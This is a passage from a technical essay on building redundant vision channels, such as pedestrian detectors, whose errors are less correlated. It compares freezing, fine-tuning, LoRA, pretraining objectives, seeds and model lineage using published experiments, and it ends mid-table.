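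Wang and Russakovsky think their conclusion differs from that of Salman and colleagues because the earlier work froze layers. That can only be part of the reason, because the tennis-ball and fence cues also survived full fine-tuning. The content of the target images seems to explain more. The cues that survived full fine-tuning were absent from the target data, since CIFAR-10 had no tennis balls and the pictures of cats and dogs had no people. The square lost its influence once the target images showed it without the usual label.

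This limits how much overwriting can help redundancy. The team has to know about a blind spot to collect the right images, but a second channel is most valuable for failures that nobody foresaw. If the team knows that reflective tape causes misses, it can add pictures of road workers to the first channel's training data. Adding them to both channels is worth doing because it lowers each channel's error rate and the joint failure probability, but the remaining failures may overlap as much as before.

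### The pretrain basin

Fine-tuning usually doesn't move two copies of a network far enough apart to give them different blind spots. A basin is a region of possible weight settings with low error on the target task, where moving in a straight line from one good setting to another doesn't raise that error.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, tested whether fine-tuned copies share a basin. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it more than once on chest X-rays and on several collections of photographs and drawings, and trained others from random weights. They blended the weights of two networks in varying proportions and measured the accuracy of each blend. Accuracy showed no marked drop when they blended two fine-tuned copies, but it collapsed when they blended two networks trained from scratch, even if both had started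 from the same random weights. Starting from the same weights therefore keeps two networks in one basin when those weights are pretrained, but not when they are random.

The fine-tuned copies were also closer to each other by other measures. On clip art, two of them were 178 units apart in weight space, while two networks trained from scratch were 822 apart. On chest X-rays, the distances were much closer, at 200 and 255. The features of two fine-tuned copies on the X-rays had a CKA similarity of 0.82 in an early block of layers and 0.16 in the last, so the copies differed mostly near the output.

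Weight distance and CKA indicate little about shared failures, so comparing the networks' mistakes is more useful. Two fine-tuned copies disagreed on fewer images than a fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch did. Higher accuracy explains some of that difference, because the fine-tuned networks made fewer errors to disagree about.

In *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model*, Kobayashi, Kiyono and colleagues (2022) come closer to measuring how often two channels fail together, which is what a safety engineer wants to know. They fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each copy was wrong on about 16% of sentence pairs, so if their errors were independent, two copies would both be wrong on less than 3%. Copies fine-tuned normally with different random seeds were both wrong on 12%. Deleting a different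 30% of the weights from each copy before fine-tuning reduced this to 11%, with an error correlation of about 0.62. The second copy still repeated about two-thirds of the first one's mistakes. On several other language tasks, the deletions reduced accuracy too much to be worthwhile.

A team might instead try to push its copies out of the basin. Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues tried this in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (2023) by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. Large steps move the network away from its current weights, and small steps let it settle again. The researchers saved a copy of the network at the end of each cycle.

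Mild cycles produced nearly identical networks, and moderate ones produced more variety within the basin. Strong cycles pushed the network out of the basin, but its test accuracy then fell with each cycle while its training accuracy stayed the same or rose. The researchers conclude that a network far from its checkpoint overfits the target data and loses the benefit of pretraining. They leave open whether leaving the basin necessarily lowers test accuracy this much or whether a better method could reduce the loss.

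The best method from Sadrtdinov and colleagues fine-tunes one network normally, then trains several others from it, each with its own short period of larger steps. Averaging the outputs of five such networks gave 64.2% accuracy on photographs of scenes, compared with 62.2% for five ordinary fine-tuned copies and 64.7% for five networks from separate checkpoints. But on images corrupted by noise, compression and the like, these combinations were less robust than ordinary ones. A car most needs its second channel in bad conditions, so the gain on clean images doesn't make up for this weakness.

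### Freezing, bias-only tuning and full fine-tuning compared

Few experiments compare shared failures across methods of adaptation, but the face experiment by Bommasani and colleagues does. Its shared backbone was CLIP, which was trained to match pictures to captions, and they ran each method with five seeds. By the homogenization ratio, fully fine-tuned models shared the fewest failures, probes shared more, and models trained from scratch shared the most.

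They also adapted the language model RoBERTa to four text tasks, including judging film reviews and detecting hate speech. Besides probing and full fine-tuning, they tried training only the head and the network's bias parameters, which are the constants that units add to their weighted sums. Because the other parameters stay frozen, the adapted models share 99.92% of the backbone's parameters.

Bias-only tuning changed less than a thousandth of the parameters, but its failures were about as homogeneous as those of full fine-tuning. Probing again produced more shared failures than either. If shared weights were what mattered, bias-only tuning should have behaved almost like probing. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that counting shared parameters is probably the wrong way to think about sharing.

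The text result applies less directly to redundant channels than it may seem, because no text was common to all four tasks. The researchers could only group the texts by gender and check whether all four models did worse on the same group. The image experiment gave both models the same faces, but one looked for earrings and the other for necklaces, so a shared failure there means that each model got its own task wrong on the same face. Both experiments favour fine-tuning over freezing, but neither gives a figure that one could use for two pedestrian detectors.

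### Which random choices separate two copies

Two training runs from one checkpoint can differ in the starting values of the head, the order of the images or the choice of images. Saxena and colleagues (2024) varied these one at a time in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*. They wanted to predict a model's accuracy on unfamiliar, unlabeled data from how often pairs of models agree. The method works only if agreement falls along with accuracy when conditions change.

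With CLIP as a frozen backbone, only different random starting values for the heads reliably made them agree less on unfamiliar images. Heads that differed only in the order of their training images, or that were each trained on their own random tenth of the data, agreed almost as often on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones, even though they were less accurate on the unfamiliar ones.

A yes-or-no detector shows what this means for joint failure. With only two possible answers, two channels disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. If their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$ and they disagree on a share d of the images, then

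$$P(\text{both wrong}) = \frac{e_1 + e_2 - d}{2}$$

Suppose each channel is right on 95% of clear images and 70% of foggy ones, and the two agree on 95% of the clear images. The table compares three possibilities for the foggy images.

| Agreement in fog | Both wrong | Share of the first channel's failures that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| Stays near its old level, at 93% | 26.5% | 12% |
| Falls as far as accuracy, to 70% | 15% | 50% |
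| Falls to the level of independent errors, 58% | 9% | 70% |

With these invented numbers, two different random heads would reduce shared failures much more than two different image orders, but the channels' failures would still be far from independent. The conversion from agreement to joint failure is exact only when there are two possible answers. With more classes, two models can disagree and both be wrong, so agreement is an imperfect guide to joint failure in most of the datasets that Saxena and colleagues used.

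They offer no theory of why the starting values matter so much, but the linear argument suggests one. Training changes a head's random starting weights only to the extent that the target features activate them. The part left unchanged has little effect on clear images but may have a large effect in fog, and it differs between two heads only if they started with different weights. If this is right, the separation comes from noise rather than from either head learning anything about foggy pedestrians, and the noise may make each head somewhat less accurate.

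Training on separate images had only a weak effect, so splitting a dataset is unlikely to do much to reduce the failures that two frozen channels share. Separate data did help when Bommasani and colleagues trained small models from scratch on credit and census records. Models trained on exactly the same records generally shared more failures than models trained on separate samples, although their individual error rates were almost identical. The difference in shared failures shrank as the samples grew. Two channels with the same pretrained backbone already have millions of training images in common before the team splits its own dataset.

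Random heads still separated the copies best under full fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin than with a frozen backbone. The difference appears in the average error of predicting accuracy from the copies' agreement. For frozen CLIP on corrupted images, this error was 15% with random heads and 37% with different image orders. For fully fine-tuned language models on one text task, the corresponding errors were 12% and 15%.

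### What freezing and fine-tuning cost in accuracy

Full fine-tuning looks like the better choice so far, but it can make each channel perform worse in unfamiliar conditions. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning with freezing the backbone on ten pairs of datasets. Each pair had a set of familiar test images and a set of shifted ones, such as sketches instead of photographs.

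| Method | Accuracy on familiar images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85% | 59% |
| Probing first, then full fine-tuning | about 86% | about 69% |

Their explanation extends the linear argument to a network with two layers, a backbone and a head. Fine-tuning changes the backbone's features for inputs like the target data but not for other inputs. The head starts from random values and adapts to the changed features, but a shifted image still produces features close to the old ones. Training the head first avoids most of this mismatch, because the backbone changes little when the head is already good. In the experiments, features changed 10 to 100 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning.

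That remedy may make the channels harder to decorrelate. It keeps both backbones closer to the shared checkpoint, and if both channels start from the same trained head, they also lose random head initialization, the only source of randomness that reliably made frozen copies differ. Training a separate head for each channel from its own random start would preserve some of that difference, but how much is unknown.

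Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning could do better than probing, even on shifted images, if the pretrained features were mediocre or the shift was small.

More recent work on simulated robots finds the same trade-off under severe shifts. In *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) trained agents to drive on a highway in clear weather, then tested them in fog, rain and darkness. Agents with a fully fine-tuned backbone handled the milder conditions, but their performance collapsed in the worst ones. With a frozen DINOv2, a self-supervised backbone, the driving score fell by only 6% in the milder conditions and 33% in the worst. For an agent whose vision was trained from scratch, the score fell by 79% and 87%.

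Freezing can also hurt performance. The frozen CLIP agent drove much worse than all the others even in clear weather, probably because CLIP's features carry too little information about where things are. Fine-tuning only the last quarter of the layers was often the best compromise, with the highest score under the hardest shift in three of four combinations of backbone and task. Jones and colleagues also tested how well each adapted backbone could still classify ImageNet images, and those that had lost the most accuracy tended to do worst under the hardest shifts. They trained each agent with only three seeds, and driving scores measure something different from detection rates, but the pattern agrees with the results on photographs.

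Moving the channels further from the checkpoint thus makes them differ more from each other, but it also makes each one more likely to fail in bad weather. A fine-tuned pair can have a lower ρ in fog than a frozen pair and still fail together more often, because each channel fails more often. For example, the joint failure probability is 25% when the error rates are 34% and the correlation is 0.6, but 26% when the error rates are 41% and the correlation is 0.4.

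Freezing the backbone also generally needs fewer labels, because only the head's few weights have to be fitted. Full fine-tuning can make better use of a large dataset, but the labels have to cover the conditions in which the channel will work, because cases missing from the fine-tuning data kept their pretrained behaviour. Using the same labels for both channels saves money, but it also gives them the same gaps and labelling mistakes.

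### One channel frozen, the other fine-tuned

If freezing and fine-tuning fail in different conditions, a team could freeze the backbone in one channel and fine-tune it in the other. The fine-tuned channel would be stronger in familiar scenes and the frozen one in unfamiliar ones. This is a small version of the forced diversity that Littlewood and Miller analysed.

The experiment with the randomly placed yellow square is the best direct evidence that this could work. After adaptation to the same target images, the frozen network was still sensitive to the square and the fine-tuned one was not. In a mixed pair, the fine-tuned channel could therefore have caught errors that the square caused in the frozen one. However, when the square was missing from the target images, both kinds of network inherited the sensitivity, so the mixed design offers much less protection against cues absent from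 the team's data.

The accuracy figures from Kumar and colleagues only loosely limit how often a frozen channel and a fine-tuned one would fail together. On shifted images, the frozen networks were wrong 34% of the time and the fine-tuned ones 41%. A pair with one of each could therefore be wrong together on anywhere from 0% to 34% of the images, or about 14% if their errors were independent. On at least 7% of all the images, the frozen channel must be right and the fine-tuned one wrong. Finding out whether that share is larger would require comparing the two image by image, which their experiments did not do.

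A weak backbone may also hurt both channels. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) built classifiers for several image datasets on a range of pretrained backbones. A backbone that gave low error rates on one dataset tended to do so on the others, even though the datasets were as different as satellite images and handwritten digits. This suggests that a backbone's quality carries over from one use to another, but the error rates are averages over whole test sets, so they do not show whether classifiers fail on the same input.

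Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, sits between freezing and full fine-tuning. It keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, which are the only part that training changes:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a matrix W with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, thin matrices of rank 8 have 16,000 adjustable values between them, compared with a million in W. Two LoRA channels could still be much less alike than two frozen ones, because the result for bias-only tuning is evidence against judging similarity by the number of trained values. Saxena and colleagues treated LoRA and full fine-tuning as one method because they saw similar trends with both. This is a reason to expect a LoRA pair to behave like a fully fine-tuned pair, but it doesn't show that their joint failure rates are equal.

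With frozen backbones or LoRA, the large weights are identical, so an engineer can store them once for both channels. If both backbones are frozen, the engineer can also compute the features once and pass them to both heads. This sharing saves memory and time but removes the redundancy, because neither head can do its job if the shared part fails. A single corrupted value in the shared copy can disable both outputs.

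## Backbones pretrained with different objectives

If each channel has its own backbone, a fault in one stored set of weights can't disable both, and the channels need not have the same blind spots. A team can get this by downloading a second checkpoint. Public backbones differ in architecture, pretraining images and pretraining objective, often all at once. The objective looks like the most promising difference, because it determines what information a backbone must represent and what it can leave out.

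### What each objective rewards

Training lowers the loss, which measures how badly the network does its task. The network develops features that help lower the loss and may never form others.

In supervised pretraining, the network assigns a probability to each possible label, and the loss is high if the correct label gets a low one. Any feature that predicts the label helps reduce the loss, even if it comes from the background, so supervised networks easily learn shortcuts such as identifying a "chainlink fence" by its chain pattern. They can also ignore whatever the labels leave out. If a photograph's only label is "bus", representing the person stepping out in front of the bus doesn't reduce the loss.

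Contrastive self-supervised training needs no labels. A program makes two altered copies of every image in a batch, and the network has to match each copy with its partner. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the features of the two copies of image i, the loss for that image is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_i \cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

where τ is a constant. The loss is low if $u_i$ is much more similar to its partner than to any other $v_j$. Properties that the alterations destroy are no help in matching, so the network learns to ignore them. SimCLR, a well-known method of this kind, crops, flips and blurs the images and distorts their colours. A backbone trained this way might be bad at noticing a high-visibility vest.

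CLIP is trained with nearly the same loss, using the caption's features as $v_i$. The image features only have to distinguish the right caption from the others in the batch. Captions usually name the main object and rarely mention which way it faces or how many people are standing at the kerb. According to *CorrCLIPv2* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), matching whole images to captions also makes the features of different parts of an image too similar and mixes an object's surroundings into its features, so a cat in a dark cage may get features closer to those of a fence.

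DINO uses self-distillation, training a student network to reproduce the output of a teacher network whose weights are a running average of the student's. The student gets heavily altered crops, and the teacher gets a larger view of the same image. This favours features that stay the same from crop to crop. The student cannot predict a small pedestrian who appears only in the teacher's view, so it may learn to represent the street but not the person. DINOv2 adds a loss on individual patches, which should help with small objects.

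Masked-image modelling hides part of an image and trains the network to fill it in. In a masked autoencoder (MAE), the network predicts the missing pixels, which trains it to represent shapes and textures. But a distant pedestrian who covers 1% of the image accounts for only about 1% of the hidden pixels, so filling that spot with road adds little to the training loss.

All this is what one would expect from the losses. Whether the backbones then fail on different images is a matter for experiment.

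### Eighty-two models compared with one

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared 82 image classifiers with a typical one, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels to 76.5% accuracy. They sorted the other models by how much their training differed from the ResNet-50's. Some differed only in their random start, 51 in hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), 17 in architecture, two in objective and 12 in pretraining dataset. The main analysis included only models with 74 to 78% accuracy.

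The table shows seven of the pairs. The last three columns follow from the published accuracies and error inconsistencies.

| Second model | Main difference from the ResNet-50 | Exactly one right | Both wrong | ρ | ResNet-50's failures it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ResNet-50 | Random start | 8.5% | 19.4% | 0.76 | 17% |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture | 14.7% | 17.1% | 0.60 | 27% |
| SimCLR | Objective | 12.8% | 17.6% | 0.65 | 25% |
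| ViT-S/16 | Architecture and a larger labelled dataset | 12.5% | 16.6% | 0.65 | 29% |
| Small CLIP, trained head | Objective and dataset | 16.9% | 15.5% | 0.54 | 34% |
| Large CLIP, zero-shot | Objective and dataset | 21.4% | 12.8% | 0.40 | 46% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Objective and dataset | 23.0% | 12.5% | 0.37 | 47% |

Error inconsistency generally rose as the models' training differed more. It was 8.5 to 11.3% for models with different hyperparameters, 10.3 to 14.7% for different architectures, and highest, at 23.0%, for ALIGN. ALIGN, an image-text model like CLIP, was used zero-shot: it classified each image by the class name that best matched it, without a head trained on ImageNet.

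Combining the outputs of the ResNet-50 and ALIGN, which was 75.5% accurate alone, gave 83.4% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for two ResNet-50s. Different training helps both because at least one model is correct on more images and because the correct model is more often the confident one. By the published figures, the combined classifier was right on about four in five of the images on which the ResNet-50 and ALIGN differed, compared with three in five for the two ResNet-50s.

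A car that brakes if either channel reports a pedestrian doesn't need to resolve such disagreements, so the column showing how often both channels are wrong matters more. Replacing the second ResNet-50 with ALIGN lowered that rate from 19.4% to 12.5%. Independent errors would have given about 6%, so even the most different pair closed only half of the gap between the identical pair and independence.

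CLIP did better on human-made objects, while the ResNet-50 did better on nature. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect this difference comes from how each dataset was collected. Even a much weaker model could improve a stronger one's accuracy if its training was different enough. Adding a zero-shot CLIP with 63.3% accuracy to the ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%. Combining a model with 82.9% accuracy with several others, none above 77.4%, raised accuracy to 86.7%.

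The zero-shot rows probably overstate how much the method lowers correlation, since a team building a pedestrian detector would train a head on its own labels. With a head trained on ImageNet, ALIGN's accuracy rises to 84.7% and its correlation with the ResNet-50 rises from 0.37 to 0.48, so some of the zero-shot difference came from ALIGN not having learned the target labels. The trained version is still the better one to pair with the ResNet-50, because the two models are then both wrong on 11.0% of images instead of 12.5%.

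### Separating the objective from the data

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues acknowledge that the ALIGN and CLIP pairs differed in both objective and images. Only two of their models counted as a change of objective alone, and one of these still learned from ImageNet labels, with help from a teacher network. They fine-tuned the other, SimCLR, on the same labels after contrastive pretraining. SimCLR's errors were less correlated with the ResNet-50's than a second ResNet-50's were, but more correlated than those of ViT-B/16, which shared the ResNet-50's objective and images but not its architecture. One model is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to think the objective matters more than the architecture.

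An earlier and broader comparison supports the same conclusion. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020), in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, compared 24 supervised networks with eight contrastive self-supervised ones, all trained on ImageNet. They used three sets of unusual images: outlines, silhouettes, and pictures combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. Errors overlapped as much between the supervised and self-supervised networks as within each group, as measured by Cohen's kappa. Most networks of both kinds relied on texture more than shape. As noise increased, networks of both kinds also tended to give a single answer for every image, which was "knife" for a supervised ResNet-50 and "clock" for three of the self-supervised networks.

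SimCLR was a partial exception, with much better results on some kinds of noise and on low-contrast images. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether this improvement comes from the contrastive objective or from the alterations SimCLR applies to its training images.

This finding may not hold for newer methods such as DINOv2, because every self-supervised network tested was a contrastive ResNet-50 with a head trained on ImageNet labels. Kappa is also imprecise on small test sets. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recalculated the results of a related benchmark and found that the confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlapped. A modest difference between objectives could therefore have gone undetected.

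Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separate objective from data most cleanly in *Data or Language Supervision*. They trained CLIP and DINO from random weights on the same 10 million images, with the same architecture and number of passes through the data. The only intended difference was that CLIP learned from the captions and DINO did not. They then froze both backbones and trained linear heads on them.

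| Test images | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| New photographs for ImageNet's classes | 53.0% | 53.5% |
| Models of car | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Species of bird | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Species of flower | 78.7% | 80.7% |

Pretraining with language made little difference to general recognition but helped a lot with telling apart different kinds of cars or birds. To see why, Liu and colleagues searched for pairs of images that one backbone considered similar and the other did not. CLIP grouped images by the type of object and by any text in them, while DINO responded more to colour and style. When each backbone was used in a model that answers questions about images, the model with CLIP scored 7.5 points higher on questions about text, and the two were nearly equal on most other tasks.

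So the objective alone changes what a backbone represents. But Liu and colleagues reported average accuracy and feature similarity, and did not count shared errors. On the car images, the averages imply that CLIP was right and DINO wrong at least 20.6% of the time, but both could have been wrong on anywhere from none to 25.3% of the images. On ImageNet, the two backbones have almost the same accuracy, and each fails on about a third of the images. Those could be nearly the same images or entirely different ones.

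Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023) compared CLIP with supervised models in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* and found that models with similar ImageNet accuracy made different types of mistakes. Two models can make different types of mistakes and still be wrong on the same image, so this result also doesn't show how often they fail together.

### Where image-text backbones share a weakness

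In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for visual differences that CLIP misses. They collected pairs of images whose CLIP features were almost identical (similarity above 0.95) but whose DINOv2 features were clearly different (similarity below 0.6). They wrote simple questions about the visible differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly, but most of the AI models tested, many of which used CLIP to process images, did worse than guessing.

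The differences fell into nine patterns, including direction, number, position and viewpoint. Larger CLIP-type models trained on more data improved on only two, colour and the state of an object. The performance of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two question-answering models built on CLIP, correlated with CLIP's at above 0.7 across the nine patterns. A weakness in the backbone can evidently carry over to a system built on it.

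The search could find only image pairs that DINOv2 separates and CLIP doesn't, so it missed any pairs that both backbones confuse, which are the dangerous ones for a redundant system. It therefore gives only limited support for pairing CLIP with DINOv2. Liu and colleagues also found their DINO less sensitive to orientation than their CLIP, the opposite of what one would expect from the dog question. Their DINO was an older method trained on far fewer images than DINOv2, so the weakness may depend more on the particular checkpoint than on the pretraining objective.

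A model can fail to match images with text even when its features contain the information needed. In *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026), one CLIP model identified spatial relations correctly 51 to 52% of the time using its usual similarity score, which is close to chance, and 81 to 84% of the time using a different readout. A detector trains its own head instead of using the similarity score, so it may avoid some of CLIP's known weaknesses.

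Two image-text backbones are still a poor choice for a redundant pair. *CompoSET* (2026) tested 22 models that encode images and text separately, including several versions of CLIP and its successor SigLIP 2, on images and captions that differ by a single edit. Although the models came from different developers and datasets, all 22 scored at or below chance. The best model chose the right caption for an image 24.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Liu and colleagues found that replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's made almost no difference to average performance, so pairing CLIP with SigLIP hardly changes the objective.

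### Different features do not guarantee different failures

If feature similarity predicted shared errors, a team could choose backbones without testing every pair. Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared the features of 64 vision models on 23 datasets. The models clustered by objective, with no obvious grouping by architecture or size. Image-text models were the most alike, whatever their architecture or training data, while self-supervised models were less similar to one another. Here too, the effects of objective and data are hard to separate, because only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets.

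Many pairs of models were both accurate and dissimilar on datasets of varied photographs such as ImageNet, but no pairs were on datasets with a single kind of subject, such as flowers, apparently because only a few features separate the classes well. Pedestrian detection is a fairly narrow task, so strong detectors may have less freedom to differ than strong ImageNet classifiers. Some researchers also expect all large models to converge on similar features as they improve, though Ciernik and colleagues found that this depends on the dataset.

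Feature similarity remains a weak guide to shared errors. Ciernik and colleagues compared it with differences in accuracy, which don't measure whether two models fail on the same image. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared it with overlap in errors and found little relationship, though they tested only a handful of models.

The disagreement also varies a lot from image to image. In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) found each image's 50 nearest neighbours according to CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised network, and counted how many the models had in common. A small predictor given only one model's features could estimate this overlap, with a correlation of 0.71 to 0.75. A team could use such a predictor to find scenes where two backbones share few neighbours, and then test whether their errors also differ there.

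### Shared errors in newer models

Recent measurements show that mixing backbones helps, but the backbones still share many errors. *G2D* (2026) paired CLIP with Qwen, a model that generates text about images, on eight classification benchmarks. On average, CLIP was right on 59.4% of images, Qwen on 63.1%, and at least one of them on 74.6%. Both were therefore wrong on about 25% of images, compared with the 15% expected if their errors were independent. Qwen was right on a little over a third of the images that CLIP got wrong.

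*Retrieval Geometry Shapes Cache-Based Clip Adaptation* (2026) examined ways of supplementing CLIP with a memory of example images. At least one of CLIP and the memory was right on 65.0% of images when the memory used CLIP's own features, and on 71.0% when it used another model's features. The memory based on the other model may have been more accurate on its own, so diversity may not explain the full six-point difference.

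*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. The models came from eight families, each sharing an architecture, training data and pretraining method. The average correlation between two models' scores on each question was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families, a difference of only 0.14. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. Part of the correlation must come from hard or ambiguous questions.

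The same backgrounds may mislead different backbones. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted animals and vehicles onto new backgrounds and used 20 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest assignment of backgrounds to objects, which included airplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea. Li then tested this assignment on new photographs with 14 classifiers that had not been used to choose it. Their accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% for random assignments of the same backgrounds. The same combinations were therefore hard for classifiers of many architectures.

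*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that background also causes many of CLIP's errors, and a larger share of them when the object's size or the viewpoint changes. Both a supervised backbone and an image-text one could plausibly fail on a pedestrian in an unexpected place, although neither experiment tested both kinds on the same images.

Some shared failures have little to do with the network. In *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026), ten networks of different designs classified the pixels of an image that records many wavelengths of light. In one run, all ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, nearly all from two classes that are hard to tell apart by their spectra. The study did not vary the pretraining objective, but changing it seems unlikely to help where the sensor records almost the same spectrum for both classes.

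### The same objective with another seed or other images

A less drastic option is to keep the objective and pretrain a second backbone from another random seed or on a different part of the data. Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) tested both in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*. They pretrained 15 networks on a very large labelled collection, varying only the seed. They also trained 244 "experts", each on one branch of the label hierarchy. For each of 19 tasks with only 1,000 training images, they fine-tuned a selection of these models and combined up to 15 of them.

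| Source of variety | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (one network) | 70.6% |
| Fine-tuning seeds | 74.9% |
| Fine-tuning settings | 75.6% |
| Pretraining seeds | 76.5% |
| Parts of the pretraining data | 76.4% |

The fairest comparison for the last two rows is with fine-tuning settings, because Mustafa and colleagues also tried several learning rates for each pretrained network. By that comparison, separate pretraining helps by about one point. The advantage was larger on altered versions of ImageNet, where the experts beat networks that differed only in fine-tuning settings by 2.2 points on average. Mustafa and colleagues suggest that this is because separately pretrained networks start in different basins.

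These accuracies are for large combinations, and the study did not report how often pairs failed together. The accuracies suggest that two backbones from separate seeds fail together less often than two copies of one checkpoint, but they don't show how much less.

A new seed can only remove blind spots that arise by chance. Suppose one in ten CLIP-type backbones is blind to cyclists seen from behind, and all of them are blind to the direction a person faces because captions never mention it. Pairs trained from different seeds would share the first blind spot 1% of the time and the second every time. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, a second seed is another draw from the same population. Changing the objective is an attempt at forced diversity, and it helps only if the new objective leaves different blind spots.

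### Different labels, one lineage

Two backbones with different names and objectives can still be closely related, because many networks learn from other networks. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs or features of a trained teacher network. If the teacher produces the same features for a person and the hedge behind them, the student's targets are also the same, so distillation does little to teach the student to distinguish the two.

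| Backbone | Stated method | Less obvious ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | Masked-image | Same ImageNet photographs as the original DINO |
| DINOv2, smaller versions | Self-supervised | Distilled from the largest DINOv2 |
| EVA-02 | Masked-image | Learned from an image-text teacher, EVA-CLIP |
| RADIO | Distillation | Learned from several teachers, including DINOv2 and CLIP |

EVA-02 is the most misleading case, because it is a worse partner for an image-text backbone than its pretraining objective suggests. Like MAE, it fills in hidden parts of images, but *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (Metz, Hill and O'Toole, 2025) notes that its training used an EVA-CLIP teacher. What it learned therefore depends on features that came from matching images with captions. The name is also ambiguous, because the 22 models in *CompoSET* include an image-text version of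 EVA-02.

RADIO combines the strengths of its teachers in one network, which makes it attractive as a single backbone. This is a disadvantage for redundancy, because pairing RADIO with DINOv2 or CLIP means pairing a student with one of its teachers.

Models of different sizes can also be related. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) notes that the developers of DINOv2 and DINOv3 trained only the largest version of each from scratch and distilled the Base and Large versions from it. A team that puts DINOv2-Base in one channel and DINOv2-Large in the other is therefore using two models distilled from the same teacher. Such pairs were among the most strongly correlated in the medical-image experiment by Choi and colleagues.

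Shared training images are harder to trace. According to *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024), the original DINO and MAE both learned from ImageNet without its labels. Many supervised backbones use the same photographs with the labels. DINOv2's 142 million images were selected automatically to resemble established datasets, so if those datasets contain few people in wheelchairs, DINOv2's images are likely to contain few as well. A useful lineage record therefore lists each checkpoint's teachers and image collections, along with the teachers' own image collections if the developers have published them.

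### What a second backbone costs

Two different backbones need two sets of weights in memory and two full computations for every frame. EVA-02 has 304 million parameters, about 0.6 gigabytes at two bytes each, so in a vehicle, memory is usually a smaller problem than computing time.

Validation also takes more work. Vishniakov and colleagues found that supervised and CLIP models differ in calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had to adjust every model's confidence to get the most out of combining the models. A confidence threshold that suits one channel may therefore be wrong for the other, so the team has to set and test each channel's threshold separately before measuring joint failures.

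Downloading a second checkpoint avoids pretraining, but checkpoints that differ only in their seed may not be available for the backbone a team wants. Liu and colleagues put the original training of CLIP at about 73,000 hours on one type of graphics processor and that of DINO at about 1,000, so pretraining a second seed takes far less compute for the original DINO than for CLIP. A smaller training run needs less compute but gives a weaker backbone. Liu and colleagues' own CLIP, trained on 10 million images, reached 65.8% on ImageNet, compared with 79.5% for the official one.

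The most serious drawback is that the second objective may suit the task badly. Metz and colleagues tested unmodified backbones on recognizing people from whole-body images taken at various distances and with changes of clothing. CLIP identified 85.0% correctly, DINOv3 28.6% and EVA-02 26.7%. Even if DINOv3's errors were independent of CLIP's, the two would both be wrong on 10.7% of images. Two channels as accurate as CLIP would both be wrong on slightly fewer images, 9.9%, even with an error correlation of 0.6.

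Fine-tuning removed most of this disadvantage. After training on faces, bodies and objects, EVA-02 reached 95 to 97% on the same test, CLIP about 95% and DINOv3 86 to 90%. On another set of images, in which people kept the same clothes, the unmodified DINOv3 scored 95.7% and CLIP 87.2%, so CLIP was not the best starting point for every test of this kind.

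## Training one channel from scratch

Two public checkpoints may share a teacher model or a collection of training photographs without any record of it. A team can avoid that problem by training one channel from random weights, because that channel inherits nothing from an earlier model.

### What random weights remove and what they leave

Training from scratch removes the inherited weights and any blind spots in them, as well as the influence of the pretraining images, labels and captions. For example, the networks trained only on CIFAR-10 did not react to the tennis-ball and fence patterns that misled networks fine-tuned from ImageNet weights.

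The two channels still share what the project itself supplies, which usually includes the target images and labels and often the architecture and camera. The from-scratch channel depends on the target images even more than the pretrained one does, because it is trained on nothing else. Suppose again that the project's 10,000 examples of pedestrians include no wheelchair users. The from-scratch channel then has no useful features for wheelchairs, whereas a pretrained backbone was probably trained on some among its millions of pictures and may have such features, even if its head never learned to use them.

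### Splitting the training data

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks from random weights, testing all eight combinations of same or different training images, architecture and initialization method ten times each. Because the networks had no pretraining, the results show how much the target data contribute to shared failures.

| Task | Training images | ρ | Average accuracy | Both wrong |
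|---|---|---|---|---|
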